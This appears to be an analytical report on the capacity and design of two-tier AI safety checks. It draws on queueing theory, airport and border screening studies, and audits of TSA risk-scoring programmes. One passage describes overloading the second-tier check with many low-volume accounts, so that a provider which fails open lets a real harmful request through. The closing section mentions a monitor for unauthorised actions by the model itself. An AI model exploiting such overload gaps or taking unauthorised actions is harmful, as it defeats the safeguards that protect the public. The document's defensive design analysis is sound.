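When several servers share one queue, an exchange waits only if all of them are busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how often this happens in 1917, for telephone switchboards. Let c be the number of servers and a the arrival rate times the mean checking time, which is also the average number of busy servers. Then

mean wait = C × mean checking time ÷ (c − a)

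where C is the probability that all servers are busy:

C = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), with X = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

In the running example, the second tier receives 500,000 exchanges a day, or 5.8 a second. If a check takes 1.5 seconds on average, about 8.7 servers are busy at any time, so the provider needs at least nine.

| Servers | Utilisation | Exchanges that have to wait | Mean wait | Wait exceeded by 1 in 100 |
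|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 96% | 88% | 4.1 s | 21 s |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 0.66 s | 4.6 s |
| 11 | 79% | 36% | 0.24 s | 2.3 s |
| 12 | 72% | 22% | 0.10 s | 1.4 s |

The tenth server cuts the mean wait by about 3.5 seconds, while the twelfth cuts it by only 0.14.

If traffic rises by 20%, ten servers are no longer enough, because 6.9 escalated exchanges arrive each second and the servers can finish only 6.7. The queue grows by 1,000 exchanges an hour, and a user who arrives after an hour waits two and a half minutes. Once traffic returns to normal, the servers need another 19 minutes to clear the backlog. If the provider instead cuts the escalation rate from 5% to 4% when traffic rises, the servers can keep up, and the mean wait is about 0.44 seconds.

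Even at normal traffic, a small rise in the escalation rate can make the wait much longer. With ten servers, the mean wait is 0.10 seconds at a rate of 4%, 2.8 seconds at 5.5% and 14 seconds at 5.7%. Above 5.76%, the queue grows without limit. Tehabsim and colleagues set simple probes for a rate of 5%, but the lowest rate among them on real prompts was 12%. At that rate, this queue would grow by about 26,000 exchanges an hour, so a badly chosen threshold could cause long delays within minutes.

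Reducing the mean checking time from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds also shortens the mean wait. With ten servers, the wait falls to 0.08 seconds, slightly less than if two servers were added instead.

The servers should also share a single queue. If each of the ten had its own queue and exchanges joined one at random, the mean wait would be 9.9 seconds instead of 0.66, because some servers would be idle while exchanges waited for others. For the same reason, large systems can run closer to full. With ten times the traffic and 100 servers, utilisation would still be 87%, but the mean wait would be under 0.02 seconds.

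### How real traffic differs

These figures assume that exchanges arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), that checking times are exponentially distributed, and that servers take exchanges in order of arrival. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined billions of requests to language models on Alibaba's cloud service, and its results conflict with several of these assumptions.

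Traffic peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. If the busiest hour in the running example brought 50% more exchanges than average, ten servers would be unable to keep up every afternoon. Fifteen would keep the mean wait in that hour to about 0.38 seconds, but many would be idle at night.

Arrivals were also often burstier than a Poisson process. A common approximation multiplies Erlang's wait by (u² + v²)/2, where u is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and v is the same ratio for service times. If u and v were both 2, the wait with ten servers would rise from 0.66 to about 2.6 seconds. Escalating a random 5% of exchanges would smooth out much of the burstiness, reducing u² from 4 to 1.15, but escalation isn't random. Xiang and colleagues traced most bursts to a few large clients, and if one of those clients suddenly submits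 thousands of biology questions, the first tier will escalate many of them at once. *FineServe* (2026), another study of real workloads, found that a realistic model must also include the number of requests that arrive within the same few milliseconds.

The assumption about checking times fits some checks better than others. Xiang and colleagues found that the lengths of ordinary model outputs fit an exponential distribution very well. Input lengths had a much longer tail, and reasoning lengths, in models that reason before answering, had two peaks. Waits may therefore be longer than the table gives if the second tier reads long conversations or writes out its reasoning.

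### Queues at airports and borders

Gilliam (1979), in *An Application of Queueing Theory to Airport Passenger Security Screening*, found that the classical queueing formulas fit airport checkpoints unusually well. Gilliam's organisation used them to help design checkpoints for a very large airport in the Middle East. Many service systems change how they work when they get busy, which makes the formulas inaccurate, but an airport checkpoint has to stay open and use the same procedure on everyone, and passengers can't go elsewhere. An AI provider's users can leave, however, and the provider can change its checks within seconds.

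Border officials also have more freedom than airports. *Performance Analysis of a Queue with Congestion-Based Staffing Policy* models US–Canadian crossings that open and close inspection booths according to the length of the line. In *Modeling Security-Check Queues*, Zhang, Luh and Wang (2011) study a crossing where everyone goes through a first inspection and officials choose what share goes on to a second. They prove that the expected waiting cost is a convex function of that share, so each additional percentage point raises it more than the last. The running example follows the same pattern, since going from 4% to 5% adds about half a second and the next half point adds two more seconds.

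*The impact of aviation checkpoint queues on optimizing security screening effectiveness* (Lee and Jacobson, 2011) considers how to divide passengers between lanes that differ in speed and accuracy. In an example from Jacobson, 2.5 passengers arrive per minute. A fast lane handles three a minute and detects 75% of threats, while a thorough lane handles one a minute and detects 90%. If everyone took the fast lane, the average time, including the wait, would be two minutes. The best fixed split sends about 18% of passengers to the thorough lane and cuts the average to 1.2 minutes. Screening some passengers thoroughly can therefore make the whole checkpoint faster, if the thorough lane would otherwise be idle. The airport can pick the 18% with the highest risk scores, so detection improves as well.

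Lee and Jacobson also develop a dynamic policy that recalculates the risk threshold whenever a passenger arrives, taking into account how many people are in each lane. It minimises a weighted sum of missed threats and time spent at the checkpoint, so the airport has to choose how much weight to give each. In a simulation of 1,000 passengers, putting all the weight on missed threats gave the highest detection, and putting it all on time gave the shortest average time at the checkpoint.

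Lee and Jacobson's *Simulation of Dynamic, Risk-Based Aviation Security Screening Policy Performance* compares this design, in which each passenger uses one lane, with one in which everybody has the fast check and some then have the thorough one too. If the two checks miss threats independently, together they detect 97.5% of threats among passengers who go through both. But the second design took more time to achieve a similar overall detection rate. An AI cascade with a probe as its first tier largely avoids the extra time, because the first check is almost instant.

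Nie, Parab and colleagues (2012), in *Simulation-based Selectee Lane queueing design for passenger checkpoint screening*, observed that some US airports had so few selectees that the lane reserved for screening them more thoroughly was often underused. They proposed assigning passengers to it based on their risk class and how many people were already in the lane. For example, the riskiest class might always go there, a middle class only if fewer than five people were in the lane, and a low-risk class only if it was nearly empty. Using arrival patterns from a medium-sized airport, they found a rule that raised the probability of a true alarm by 4.75% over current practice. This appears to be a relative increase, so a detection rate of 80% would become about 84%. The improvement is modest but required no new equipment.

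Other models of two inspection queues choose the number of machines along with the threshold. In *A Modelling Framework for Managing Risk-Based Checkpoint Screening Systems*, Wang (2015) minimises congestion subject to a budget and a required level of security. *Simulation optimization in security screening systems* (2021) designs lanes for cars and trucks at the US–Canadian border under limits on budget and waiting time.

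*A Queueing Analysis of a Security-Check System* (Wang, 2018) models Chinese high-speed railway stations, which have a quick lane for some passengers, such as officials, and a strict lane for everyone else. When the quick lane is full, all newcomers go to the strict lane. A longer quick lane shortened the strict queue, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the lane grew. Overflow therefore never weakens a passenger's check. At an AI provider, the strict check is the one that fills up, so overflow has to go somewhere less safe or less convenient.

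### Thresholds that change with load

An AI provider could apply Nie's idea by escalating more exchanges when servers are idle and fewer when they are busy. *CascadeServe* (2024) describes such a system for machine learning in general. The system often calls its accurate, compute-intensive models under light load and relies more on models that need less compute when load is heavy. It adjusts the thresholds for small changes in load and adds or removes models for large ones.

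The running example needs fifteen servers for its afternoon peak. If traffic at night is half the daily average, the provider could use those servers to escalate 15% of exchanges at night instead of 5%, without making waits longer than in the afternoon. This would raise both recall and the number of false flags at night.

A load-dependent threshold does less good against an attacker who can choose when to send a query. The attacker would wait for the busiest hour, and the lower threshold at night would catch only people who didn't know about the pattern. A provider should therefore judge the threshold by its recall at peak load. It could also use spare capacity at night to recheck stored exchanges from the afternoon, so that an attacker couldn't avoid the check by choosing the hour.

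### Several checks on one chip

A checkpoint lane serves one person at a time, but a graphics processor usually runs many checks together in a batch. At the speeds Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured for a small model, an Nvidia chip generating 500 tokens of reasoning per check can finish about 0.9 checks a second if it runs them one at a time, or 4.7 if it runs them in batches of sixteen. The running example's 5.8 checks a second would need seven chips without batching and two with it. Batching makes each check take about three times as long, even when there is no queue.

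How the system forms batches also affects the delay. If it waits until it has sixteen exchanges, the first one waits an average of 2.6 seconds, and longer when traffic is lighter. In the simplest kind of batching, which *Multi-Bin Batching for Increasing LLM Inference Throughput* (2024) assumes, results come back only when the longest check in the batch finishes. With exponential checking times averaging 1.5 seconds, a batch of eight would take about 4.1 seconds. Grouping exchanges of similar expected length reduces the time that short checks spend waiting for long ones. Yang and colleagues analyse elastic batching, in which a finished request leaves without waiting for the rest of its batch.

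### Checking before, during or after the answer

How much a queue matters depends on when the user sees the answer. If the provider holds back every escalated answer until the second tier has finished, the running example with ten servers adds an average of 2.2 seconds to each of 500,000 exchanges, or about 300 hours of waiting a day, nearly all of it by harmless users. *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants* (Song and Zhuang, 2015) assumes that long waits deter honest applicants but not adversaries, who are patient. Someone seeking help with a weapon would presumably tolerate a few seconds' delay, so the wait inconveniences harmless users without improving security by itself.

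If the check runs while the user reads the answer, most people notice nothing, but they receive some of the text before the check finishes. At 50 tokens a second, a delay of 2.2 seconds lets through about 110 tokens. In the example's overload, with a queue of two and a half minutes, the model could write 7,500 tokens before the second tier interrupted it. A long queue therefore means that the check happens after the answer instead of during it, even though the provider hasn't changed any settings.

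OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to its software for developers who add their own checks, makes holding back output until it has been checked the default. It recommends this for uses where safety or compliance is critical, and describes streaming as faster but less safe. OpenAI uses both approaches for its own checks. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI may respond to a possible policy violation by delaying a user's output while it runs additional checks, and the user receives none of the output if it fails. But *Cybersecurity checks* warns that certain business customers may receive an error partway through a streamed answer.

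Holding back answers from only a few accounts keeps the total delay small, but it can still use up the second tier's capacity. If an account sends a high volume of risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional checks on everything that account sends to some models, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. If such accounts produced 1% of the running example's traffic, the escalation rate would rise from 5% to 5.95%, which is more than ten servers can handle.

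A system can also hold back text for only a moment at a time. *SentGuard* (2026) shows the user each sentence only after checking it, but most of the checking happens while the model writes the next one. This works if checks keep pace with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this as the checking time divided by the time the model takes to write a token. A check that easily keeps up with a large, slow model may barely keep up with a small, fast one.

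Frequent checks also multiply the arrival rate. SentGuard makes 16 calls for a typical response in its test. If the running example's second tier examined every escalated answer four times, at 1.5 seconds each, it would need at least 35 servers. It is therefore usually better for the lightweight first tier to monitor the text continuously and call the second tier only when a score crosses the threshold.

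### Measured delays

Most published delay figures are for quick checks that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a small language model that answers with a single token, either allow or block. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) turns a prompt into a list of numbers and applies a simple classifier to it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares activation probes with separate safety models, and *ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token as the model writes it.

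| Source | Type of check | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* | Probe using activations already computed | 4 ms |
| *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* | Separate model with 7–9 billion parameters | 50–90 ms |
| *Persona Guardrail* | Small model, one-token verdict | Median 19–25 ms; 1 in 10 above about 60 ms |
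| *Reflex-Guard* | Simple classifier on the prompt | Median 41 ms; 1 in 100 above 326 ms |
| *ADTGuard* | Every token during writing | 2.3 ms per token |
| *SentGuard* | Once, after the full response | 36 ms |
| *SentGuard* | Every sentence, with writing paused | 576 ms |
| *SentGuard* | Every sentence, overlapping with writing at 320 tokens a second | 102.5 ms |

The tests used different hardware and texts, so small differences between rows mean little. Most of these delays would be hard to notice, though 2.3 milliseconds per token adds up to more than a second over a 500-token answer. SentGuard's figures come from replaying responses in a simulation. They show why overlap helps, because pausing for 16 checks of 36 milliseconds each adds the full 576 milliseconds.

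Persona Guardrail was the only one of these with published results at several levels of traffic. Its median delay rose by 6 milliseconds as traffic grew from 5 to 50 requests a second on one chip, which suggests that the chip was far from capacity. The figures exclude network delays and are for texts of at most 4,096 tokens. Reflex-Guard's slowest 1% of requests took at least eight times as long as its median request, so a provider that monitors only the median could miss serious delays.

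A second tier that reasons before its verdict will be much slower. Neither OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 nor its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* gives the delay. The help page says only that a check can make a response take longer than usual, so the running example's 1.5 seconds remains an assumption. Without the checking times and the number of servers, outsiders can't calculate how close such a system is to overload.

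### When the second tier is full

If traffic in the running example stays 20% above normal all day, the first tier escalates 600,000 exchanges, but ten servers can check at most 576,000. The provider must decide what to do with the other 24,000.

It could let the 24,000 exchanges through unchecked, which engineers call failing open. If they were a random selection, they would include about five harmful exchanges, four of which the second tier would have caught. Refusing them all, or failing closed, would stop those five but also refuse nearly 24,000 harmless exchanges, four times as many as the system wrongly flags on such a day. At the invented price of ten cents per wrong refusal, this costs about $600 for each harmful exchange that the second tier would have caught. A provider worried about weapons should probably pay that. A provider could also send the overflow to a less capable model,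 which is milder than refusing.

Holding exchanges until a server is free works for short surges but not for lasting ones. If the provider limits the wait to five seconds, a lasting surge pushes the wait to that limit in about two minutes. From then on, almost every escalated user waits nearly five seconds, and 4% of exchanges still run out of time, so the provider still needs a rule for handling them.

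It is better to choose which exchanges to leave out. Raising the threshold until the first tier escalates slightly less than 4.8% of traffic leaves out the least suspicious exchanges and keeps the queue stable. The provider can store those exchanges and check them later. Ten servers could check all 24,000 in an hour of otherwise idle time. How much this reduces recall depends on the first tier. Tehabsim and colleagues' results show that even a small change in the threshold can reduce it a lot, so a provider should measure the loss before relying on this rule.

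Servers can also check the most suspicious exchanges first. With ten servers at normal traffic, giving priority to the highest-scoring fifth of exchanges would cut their mean wait from 0.66 to 0.10 seconds and raise the mean wait for the rest to 0.80 seconds. This makes sense when users are already reading the answers, because it sooner interrupts those most likely to be harmful. When the provider is holding answers back, the delay prevents harm, so the provider could reasonably check the least suspicious exchanges first.

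TSA once relieved queues at US airports by sending more people through the lighter check. Its Managed Inclusion programme directed some travellers who hadn't enrolled in PreCheck to the faster PreCheck lanes. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2015 that the purposes included using those lanes more efficiently and giving at least a quarter of passengers expedited screening. TSA first assessed these travellers, for example with dogs or tests for traces of explosives. But the Congressional Research Service's *Waiting in Queue* says TSA phased the programme out in 2015 over concerns about security and the value of PreCheck membership. When a shortage of screeners and growing passenger numbers later caused long lines, one option discussed was bringing the programme back.

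Failing open is most dangerous when a model can take actions as well as write text, because a later review can't undo a cyberattack that the model has already carried out. For software that takes sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI tells developers to check each proposed action before it runs and to fail closed if the review is unavailable. This advice covers the developers' own reviews, not what OpenAI's checks do when they are overloaded.

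Breakdowns raise the same choice as overload. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives each tier's reliability as above 99.9%. At ten million exchanges a day, a 0.1% failure rate in the first tier would affect 10,000 exchanges a day. If the failures were random, they would include only one harmful exchange every ten days. The number could be far higher if attackers could cause failures or detect them as they happened.

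Attackers could easily overload the second tier in the running example. Ten servers have room for only 0.88 more escalated exchanges a second, or about 3,200 an hour. A thousand accounts could fill that by each sending three or four suspicious but harmless questions an hour, and the Chinese laboratories' campaign against Anthropic used about 24,000 accounts. A provider that failed open would then let the attacker's real request through unchecked with some of the overflow. Limiting how much of the second tier one account can use would contain the sudden bursts from single large clients that Xiang and colleagues found, but it would not stop a thousand accounts that each ask so little. For that, the provider needs spare servers it can start quickly, or a rule that holds or refuses the most suspicious exchanges when there is no room to check them.

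## How risk scoring of travellers and cargo has performed

The allocation models of McLay and others start from a risk score for each traveller. US airlines began scoring travellers in practice in 1998, and official auditors have since examined several programmes that use such scores. A programme of this kind can pick the wrong people, search the right people but find nothing, or save little time by screening everyone else more lightly.

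A number called lift describes how well a score picks people out:

lift = share of dangerous travellers selected ÷ share of all travellers selected

Random selection has a lift of 1. A system with a lift of 3 selects dangerous travellers three times as often as travellers in general.

### The hijackers whom the computer selected

The 1998 system, the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), compared each booking with a set of rules and a government watchlist. The rules were secret, but INFORMS cites press reports that they covered frequent-flyer status and how the passenger had bought the ticket. CAPPS also selected some passengers at random.

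On September 11, 2001, CAPPS flagged 10 of the 19 hijackers, according to *Notes*, the endnotes to the 9/11 Commission's report. TSA officials later estimated that 15% of passengers needed extra screening under CAPPS, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004). If the rate was the same in 2001, the hijackers were flagged at 3.5 times the rate of passengers overall (a lift of 53% ÷ 15%). Random selection at that rate would have picked ten or more of the 19 only about once in 7,000 tries.

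This is probably the best evidence that a traveller score can work, but it is weaker than it looks. Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, was apparently one of the random picks. American Airlines' ticket agents also selected passengers by hand, for example if they lacked proper identification. CBS News' *Hijackers Aroused Suspicion* gives an earlier count by US officials of nine selected hijackers, only six of them chosen by the computer. Two of the other three had irregular identity documents, and the third was travelling with one of those two. Counting only the six, the lift falls to 2.1, and random selection would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

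The hijackers weren't independent cases either, since several booked and travelled together. Nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights were selectees, compared with one of the nine on the two United flights. A score that was equally likely to select each hijacker would rarely produce such a split.

Selection had almost no consequences. According to the 9/11 Commission, only passengers who checked bags could be selected, and the airline then either screened those bags for explosives or held them until the passenger had boarded. Atta's bags were held until he was on board. These measures might have stopped someone who wanted to blow up a plane without being on it, but the hijackers intended to be on board and used knives. The Commission's *Staff Statement 3* calls checked-baggage screening "not relevant to the 9/11 plot". As a two-tier cascade, the system flagged about half of the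 attackers in the first tier but had a recall of zero in the second, which was designed to stop bombs in checked bags.

### Why nobody can properly validate a score

Even if the score had produced all ten selections and the 19 hijackers had been independent, its true recall could have been between 29% and 76%. Measuring recall to within ten percentage points would take data on about 100 independent attackers. INFORMS adds that past terrorists may be a poor guide to future ones. An AI provider can test its check on exchanges by hiring people to attack it, but a score for whole accounts would be much harder to test.

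TSA ran into this problem with CAPPS II, its planned replacement for CAPPS. Passengers would have given their full name, home address, phone number and date of birth, and commercial data companies would have scored how likely these details were to be genuine. The system would then have used government databases, including classified ones, to classify each passenger as an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. TSA expected to select 1–3% of passengers instead of 15%, partly because better identity checks would reduce mistaken selections.

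By January 2004 TSA had tested the system's search tools on 32 simulated passenger records, which it had made from the itineraries of employees and contractors. It wanted 1.5 million real records, but airlines wouldn't hand them over because of privacy concerns. TSA officials told GAO that the small test had demonstrated the tools' effectiveness, but a system that handles all 32 records correctly could have an error rate as high as 9%. The 1.5 million records would probably not have included any terrorists, but they would have helped to measure false positives and to show whether the system could cope with its expected peak of 300 assessments a second, seven times the daily average.

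CAPPS II would also have needed a much better score than its predecessor to select the same 53% of attackers, with a lift of about 18 if it picked 3% of passengers and 53 if it picked 1%. In a 2004 analysis summarised by INFORMS, the operations researcher Arnold Barnett concluded that prescreening may improve security if selectees get closer screening than before, everyone else gets no less than before, and the share selected doesn't fall. CAPPS II would not have met the last condition. TSA dropped it in July 2004 after spending $100 million, and INFORMS gives privacy as the reason.

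TSA did compare travellers selected by a later programme, Quiet Skies, with random passengers. Quiet Skies began in 2012 and used rules about travel patterns to select people who were not on any terrorist watchlist. In 2020 TSA's head, David Pekoske, said that 58 travellers monitored under the programme since 2014 were later added to the watchlist. He argued that this made its selectees "approximately 30 times more likely" than random passengers to pose a high risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020).

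The lift of 30 is high, but it measures agreement with the government's own suspicions, and none of the 58 people had to have planned an attack to be counted. One rule selected people whose bookings contained information linked to somebody already on the watchlist. That link, or anything officials learned by monitoring the selectee, could later help put the selectee on the watchlist too.

The number of people selected matters as much as the lift, because

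share of dangerous travellers selected = lift × share of all travellers selected

The journalist Matt Taibbi told a Senate hearing that air marshals, who are armed undercover officers on passenger planes, followed up to 50 people a day under Quiet Skies. TSA screened about 2 million passengers a day, according to *Secure Flight* (Grover, 2014). Fifty is 0.0025% of that, so even with a lift of 30, air marshals would have been following fewer than one in 1,000 of the high-risk travellers. The programme's checkpoint searches may have covered more people.

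Cargo scores are no easier to validate. US customs officials score containers with the Automated Targeting System, which relies largely on shipping paperwork. Wein and colleagues guessed how well such software picks out nuclear weapons, and their guess amounts to a lift of only 1.7 (5% ÷ 3%). Drug smuggling is common enough that officials can check scores against drug seizures. But someone smuggling a single bomb may not use the same shippers or routes as a drug gang, so a score that is good at finding cocaine could still be useless for finding a bomb.

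### Matching names to a watchlist

Secure Flight, which TSA began using in January 2009 and extended to all airlines by November 2010, started with the easier task of comparing passengers' details with the No Fly List of people who may not board and the Selectee List of people who must be searched more closely. Because a passenger either is or isn't the person on the list, TSA could measure the accuracy of the matching by running listed names through the system, with realistic misspellings and missing details, and counting how many it failed to match. In 2009 GAO recommended testing the matching periodically, and TSA agreed.

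Five years later TSA still had no performance measure for matching errors, according to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014). At GAO's request, TSA compiled a list of passengers on two high-risk lists whom the system had missed between November 2010 and July 2013. The government has kept the number secret, but it is a minimum because it includes only misses that somebody noticed. GAO later reported that TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had developed a way to record such errors.

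Perfect matching would still miss a dangerous person who isn't on the list. A listed person could also evade it by booking under another name and showing a matching false document, as GAO pointed out in 2009. After a man tried to bomb a flight to the US in December 2009, TSA added rules that select passengers who may not be on any watchlist. Secure Flight became partly a risk-scoring system, and it now sorts passengers into high, low and unknown risk.

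A correct selection is also useless if nobody acts on it. GAO found that between May 2012 and February 2014 checkpoint staff made errors in carrying out Secure Flight's decisions, and that TSA had no regular process for finding out why. Under Quiet Skies, some airlines failed to put the special code on selectees' boarding passes, so checkpoint officers didn't search those travellers.

### What the extra inspections found

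Quiet Skies selectees at first received only a closer search at the checkpoint. In March 2018, TSA began sending air marshals to watch them in the airport and on the plane. The intelligence work used to pick people out cost about $1.2 million over the programme's first six years, according to Homeland Security Today. With air marshals, the programme cost $200 million a year, according to DHS. At 50 people a day, that is about $11,000 per person per day.

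DHS's inspector general found only one case in fiscal years 2015 to 2019 in which the programme led to a passenger being denied travel, according to The Points Guy. Taibbi testified that the programme never led to an arrest. The inspector general's audit of November 2020 also found that TSA had set no goals for the programme and so could not measure whether it made flying safer. TSA disputed this but agreed to create an oversight council and performance measures.

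The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports that DHS ended Quiet Skies in June 2025, saying it had "failed to stop a single terrorist attack". By itself, this is weak evidence against the programme, because even a perfect one would have stopped no attacks if no selectee ever attempted one. The stronger argument is that Quiet Skies spent $200 million a year on a few dozen people a day with almost no documented results, even by easier measures such as arrests or weapons found.

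Behaviour detection has a similar weakness. Under its SPOT programme, TSA stationed officers at airports to look for signs of high-risk behaviour. Air marshals on Quiet Skies flights used a checklist to note whether a passenger fidgeted, sweated, trembled, stared, or even touched their face or went to the bathroom.

Harmless people do all of these things. Suppose that 60% of attackers and 20% of other passengers show enough signs to be selected, and that one passenger in 10 million is an attacker. Officers would have to question about 3.3 million harmless people for each attacker they picked out, even though the lift is 3. Both percentages are guesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* (2014) listed SPOT's efficacy among the issues for Congress, seven years after TSA began expanding the program nationally.

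Covert tests give firmer numbers, but only about the search at the checkpoint. A tester tries to carry a hidden mock weapon through, and the agency counts how often officers find it. If they missed 20 in 100 tests, the true miss rate would probably be between 13% and 29%. No agency could get such an estimate by waiting for real attacks. However, this rate applies only to people carrying the kind of weapon tested. The tests can't show whether the risk score would have selected a real attacker, because the tester's bookings and travel history are invented.

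Good test results also don't guarantee that screeners will stop attackers. In the two years before September 11, the aviation regulator evaluated screeners at the three airports where the hijackers boarded the planes they seized. The 9/11 Commission reports that Newark met or exceeded the national average for metal detection, X-rays and physical searches. Boston was below average on metal detection, and Washington Dulles was below average on metal detection and X-rays, but hijackers got through screening at all three airports. An above-average score means little if the average is poor, or if the tests use different objects from those attackers carry.

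In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress about problems in how TSA applied its risk assessment rules and failures in passenger and baggage screening (DHS OIG, 2015).

### Faster lanes for low-risk travellers

TSA PreCheck, which began in October 2011, uses risk assessment to relax screening. Its passengers could keep on their shoes, belts and light jackets and leave laptops in their bags. At first most of them came from lists of known travellers. By April 2014 about 5.6 million people were eligible through such lists, according to Vicinanzo. Applicants gave fingerprints and proof of identity, and TSA checked their backgrounds.

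That was too few people to fill the lanes. To reach its target of a quarter of all passengers by the end of 2013, TSA began to score every passenger automatically and to admit passengers with low risk scores who had never applied. In October 2013 the number of people receiving expedited screening rose by about 300%, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014). A target like this fixes the share of people who get the lighter check, regardless of how well the score measures their risk.

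TSA also expanded Managed Inclusion, which used random selection, behaviour detection officers, and dogs or explosives swabs to choose unenrolled travellers for the PreCheck lanes. TSA had tested each layer and judged it effective, but it hadn't tested the combination, and in 2014 it couldn't show GAO a plan for doing so. The separate results don't show how well the combination works, because the layers may all miss the same people. Dogs and swabs, for example, wouldn't detect an attacker carrying only a knife. Relying on behaviour detection is also more dangerous here than in SPOT, because an attacker who appears calm gets a lighter search than he would have without it.

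In one mistake that became public, TSA printed a PreCheck mark on the boarding pass of a convicted felon who had neither enrolled nor come in through Managed Inclusion. Homeland Security Today reports that an officer recognised the traveller and told a supervisor, who ordered the officer to let the traveller use the PreCheck lane. The officer had better information than the score was based on but no power to act on it. TSA changed its scoring rules in 2015 and cut back Managed Inclusion, and the number of people receiving expedited screening fell by 20%, according to AMU Edge.

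The main argument for such lanes is that they free capacity. If a PreCheck passenger takes half as much staff time as other passengers, putting a quarter of passengers in those lanes frees an eighth of all staff time. That time could give one in six of the remaining passengers a second check of the same length, or shorten everyone's queue. Suppose also that the lighter check catches ten percentage points fewer threats, and that attackers are half as common among PreCheck passengers as among the rest. About 14% of attackers would then use the fast lane, and overall detection would fall by only 1.4 points, before counting any benefit from the freed staff. If every attacker could get into the lane, detection would fall by the full ten points.

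These figures are invented, but the basic trade is reasonable, and it depends less on finding terrorists than Quiet Skies did. PreCheck only has to identify a large group with a somewhat smaller share of attackers than average, and a background check can plausibly do that. It is harder to believe that the share is smaller among travellers whom TSA chose partly at random to meet a target. Barnett warned that an earlier trusted-traveller scheme would, in the worst case, make screening more efficient without making it any better at identifying terrorists.

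Exempting low-risk passengers from a check doesn't always save much time. Before 2001, airlines resisted matching every checked bag to a passenger on board, and CAPPS let them do this only for the passengers it selected. Barnett and colleagues tested matching for all passengers in a large experiment at several US airports. INFORMS reports that one flight in seven was delayed, by about seven minutes each, so exempting low-risk passengers saved an average of about one minute per flight. PreCheck's advantage has also shrunk, because by September 2025 TSA had stopped making other passengers take off their shoes.

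INFORMS describes an analysis in which scanning only selectees' bags for explosives bought much more security per dollar than scanning all bags. When a later version allowed for deterrence, the value of scanning all bags depended on how many attacks it discouraged. Deterrence could justify a good deal of screening that never finds anything, including Quiet Skies, though that programme can't have deterred many people before the public heard about it in 2018. Nobody can count the attackers who were deterred, so an auditor can never rule out an agency's claim that its screening deterred some.

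### Errors that follow a person

Random checks spread the inconvenience among travellers. At a rate of 15%, someone who takes 20 flights a year can expect about three extra searches. A risk score could produce the same average by selecting one traveller on every flight and six others on hardly any. Since almost all the people selected are harmless, most of those searched repeatedly have done nothing to deserve it, and the rules that selected them are usually secret.

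The mistakes can also last. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 kept people on the Quiet Skies list after TSA should have removed them. The designers of CAPPS II planned an appeals process, but TSA had no authority to correct errors in the commercial and government databases that the system would have used. At the 2025 hearing, printed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program* (2026), Senator Gary Peters said that in 2023 at least 22 mechanisms could lead to extra screening or a refusal to let someone board. Travellers get no explanation of which one affected them. Peters said that Arab, Muslim and South Asian Americans were especially likely to be affected. TSA has denied singling people out by race or religion.

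Mark Crowder, an air marshal, told the same hearing that he discovered in 2021 that his wife was in the system as a domestic terrorist. The entry accused her of entering the US Capitol during the riot of January 6, 2021, but Crowder said she had attended a rally that day and gone back to her hotel. Air marshals followed her on about 13 trips before the surveillance stopped in April 2023, and officers also searched her mother and daughter when they travelled with her. She was on a watchlist and not in Quiet Skies, so ending Quiet Skies would not have helped her. DHS later said several dozen participants in the January 6 protests had been put on a TSA watchlist without any evidence of wrongdoing, according to The Washington Times (2025).

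The best-known Quiet Skies selectee was Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became Director of National Intelligence. Air marshals followed her on at least five flights in 2024. Her supporters believed this was punishment for criticising Kamala Harris on television on July 22 that year. When DHS closed the programme, it said officials had used it against political opponents. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025) calls DHS's claim a lie.

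The documents suggest that Gabbard was matched automatically. The HSGAC Minority (2025), the Democrats on the Senate committee, cite written answers from TSA under the Trump administration, which had no obvious reason to defend the previous administration. TSA wrote that she first matched a rule on July 20, two days before the interview, and that no official had influenced the selection. Someone on the terrorist watchlist had booked her flight, and his contact details were in her reservation. TSA cleared her on August 2 under a standard rule that removes such a match after three encounters or 20 days, whichever comes first.

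The rule was working as designed when teams of air marshals followed a former member of Congress because of who had booked her ticket. At least one air marshal asked a colleague why she was a suspect, but the surveillance continued. A time limit like the one that cleared her doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake, and it at least keeps a false match from lasting for years, as the one for Crowder's wife did.

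## What AI providers do with flagged queries and risky accounts

An AI provider has to decide how much to do about each flag, and nearly all flags in a system like the running example fall on harmless users. The response can be too weak, as when CAPPS selected about half of the September 11 hijackers but did almost nothing about them, or too strong, as when Quiet Skies sent teams of air marshals to follow people who had done nothing wrong.

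### From a refusal to a ban

The simplest response to a flagged query is to refuse it. When a developer's software queries Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 directly, the system by default blocks a flagged request and returns the category of the problem, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The developer can then send the request to another model.

A provider can pause a task and leave the next step to the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, describes a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. This works because the user isn't the suspect, whereas asking a suspected attacker to confirm a request would achieve little.

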